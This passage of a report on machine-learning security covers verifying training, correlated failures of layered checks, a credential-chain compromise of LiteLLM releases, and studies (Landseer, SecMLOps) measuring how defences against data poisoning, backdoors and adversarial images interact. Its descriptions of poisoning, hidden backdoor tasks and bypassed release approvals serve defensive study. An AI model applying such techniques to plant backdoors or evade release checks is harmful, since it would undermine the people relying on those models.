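Alternatively, the trainer can express each training step as a set of equations and produce a short cryptographic proof that the new weights satisfy them. A customer can check the proof quickly, without repeating the training or seeing the data. Producing the proof takes far more computation than the training step, because it has to account for every multiplication. Replaying random segments is therefore more practical for large models.

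Both methods show only that the declared procedure produced the declared weights, so neither detects poisoned examples or a hidden second task in what the trainer declared.

### When separate checks fail together

No single check covers every stage, so a team has to combine several. Suppose two checks each miss 20% of attacks. If their failures are independent, together they miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If they fail on the same attacks, they still miss 20%. False alarms accumulate as well. Five independent checks that each stop 2% of sound models will together stop

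1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%.

The October attack shows that security controls can look separate but all depend on the same few accounts. LiteLLM's first report stated that the attacker had to overcome several independent controls, but one uncancelled key led to the owner's token, and that token led to the other two. The attacker also used the owner's token to switch off the code's protection.

Defences that change a model can also interfere with one another. *Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for measuring this. A user supplies a model, a dataset and a list of defences, each of which works before, during or after training, or once the model is in use. Landseer runs the valid combinations in different orders, measures accuracy, and scores each defence on its purpose, such as resistance to poisoning. Combinations that begin with the same steps reuse the results of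 those steps, which saves a lot of computation.

To find the cause of a change, Landseer compares each combination with the same combination minus one defence. It then searches for the smallest combination that shows the effect. For example, if defences A, B and C perform badly together, and A and C still perform badly without B, the problem comes from A and C.

Sharma and colleagues selected 35 defences from the research literature but had difficulty getting them to run. Eleven had no public code, four were made for tables of data instead of images, and six had faults that nobody could repair. They added 11 of the remaining 14 to Landseer. A company that wants to combine published defences may find that fewer than half are usable.

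### Combinations that helped and interfered

Sharma and colleagues tested about 700 combinations on a small image classifier. Several included adversarial training, which also trains the model on images slightly altered to fool it. Others included a watermark, a hidden mark that lets a model's owner prove that someone has copied it.

| First defence | Second defence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| removing unusual examples before training | adversarial training | both improved by more than 5% |
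| adversarial training | a further defence against altered images after training | resistance to altered images improved by more than 5% |
| removing unusual examples before training | watermark in the training data | no change |
| removing backdoors after training | training with added noise to protect privacy | no interference |
| adversarial training | removing backdoors after training | interfered |
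| watermark in the training data | removing backdoors after training | interfered |
| watermark in the training data | adversarial training | interfered |
| training with added noise to protect privacy | a defence against altered images after training | interfered |

Backdoor removal tools are likely to damage this kind of watermark because it is itself a harmless backdoor, which the owner plants through special training examples.

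How well two defences worked together also depended on when they were applied. Adversarial training worked well with a filter that removed suspicious examples before training, but conflicted with a tool that repaired the model afterwards. A team that wants protection from both poisoning and altered images should therefore try filtering the data first.

The order of the steps also mattered. If adversarial training followed, removing unusual examples before adding the watermark worked better, probably because the filter otherwise flags the watermark's special examples as suspicious and deletes some of them.

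Landseer's results agreed with at least one earlier study for 13 of the 15 previously studied pairs of defences. Defences applied before or during training affected other defences in more than 95% of combinations, whereas those applied later seemed easier to combine. Sharma and colleagues count improvements as interference, so these effects were not necessarily harmful.

Some of the smaller effects may be noise. Sharma and colleagues counted any change above 2% as interference, but they accepted differences of up to 3% when they reproduced earlier results, because repeated runs normally vary by about that much. One larger effect is also hard to explain. With five other defences already in place, adding a tool that explains the model's decisions improved resistance to altered images by more than 5%, even though such a tool normally leaves the model unchanged. All the results come from one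 dataset and one type of model, so a company would have to repeat the tests on its own data and models.

### Four defences for a pedestrian detector

In their SecMLOps study, Zhang and colleagues tested one combination in more depth on a system that finds pedestrians in street photographs. They used 2,975 images for training and 500 for testing. The first defence mixed pieces of different training images so that a poisoned label had less influence. During training, they used adversarial training and stopped once the results no longer improved. After training, they used distillation, which transfers what one model has learned to another.

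They attacked the system in three ways. The poisoning attack changed about 10% of the pedestrian labels to labels for objects such as trees or streetlights. The other two, FGSM and DeepFool, made small changes to the images given to the finished model. The table shows the average share of pedestrians that the system missed, counting only those reasonably large and visible.

| Attack | Missed without defences | Missed with all four defences |
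|---|---|---|
| none | 9.9% | 11.4% |
| poisoning | 21.7% | 12.8% |
| FGSM | 35.6% | 14.9% |
| DeepFool | 38.4% | 18.1% |
| poisoning and FGSM | 46.2% | 17.6% |
| poisoning and DeepFool | 52.5% | 18.6% |
| FGSM and DeepFool | 61.4% | 22.8% |

The defences helped against every attack. With 15% of the labels poisoned, the model missed about 22% of pedestrians with the full set of defences and about 30% with only the most effective one, adversarial training with early stopping. But Zhang and colleagues found that this defence alone sometimes did as well as the full set or better. In those cases, the other defences added overhead but no protection.

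The undefended model would do better at an ordinary release gate because it misses fewer pedestrians when there is no attack. Zhang and colleagues propose requiring a model to keep at least 80% of its normal performance under attack. If performance is measured as the share of pedestrians found, the undefended model fails because it keeps only 71% under FGSM, while the defended model passes with 96%.

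How much the defences reduce accuracy is less clear. The table shows an increase of 1.5 percentage points in missed pedestrians without an attack. In another experiment, apparently also without an attack, adversarial training of the same strength raised the miss rate from 11.3% to 16.35%. That experiment used a different stopping rule, which may explain part of the gap. Doubling the strength raised the miss rate to 23.65%, and training took 450 rounds, compared with 290 without defences.

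The protections increased the time per image from 39 to 47 milliseconds. Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase to adversarial training, which is surprising because adversarial training changes a model's weights but not the number of calculations it performs. They also report that checking the input images adds 5 to 8 milliseconds, which could account for the whole increase. Security monitoring used another 2.3 gigabytes of memory and 12% to 15% more processor time. Storing the model's numbers less precisely reduced the slowdown to 8% and kept 94% of the resistance to attacks.

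Zhang and colleagues tested only these four defences. They also want every model to have a signed record of its data, settings and training machines, and two people to approve each new version. LiteLLM's October release had a signature and two approvals, but the attacker obtained both approvals with stolen accounts. Two approvals are much stronger if each person has to confirm on a separate physical device, because an attacker can't copy the device from a build system.
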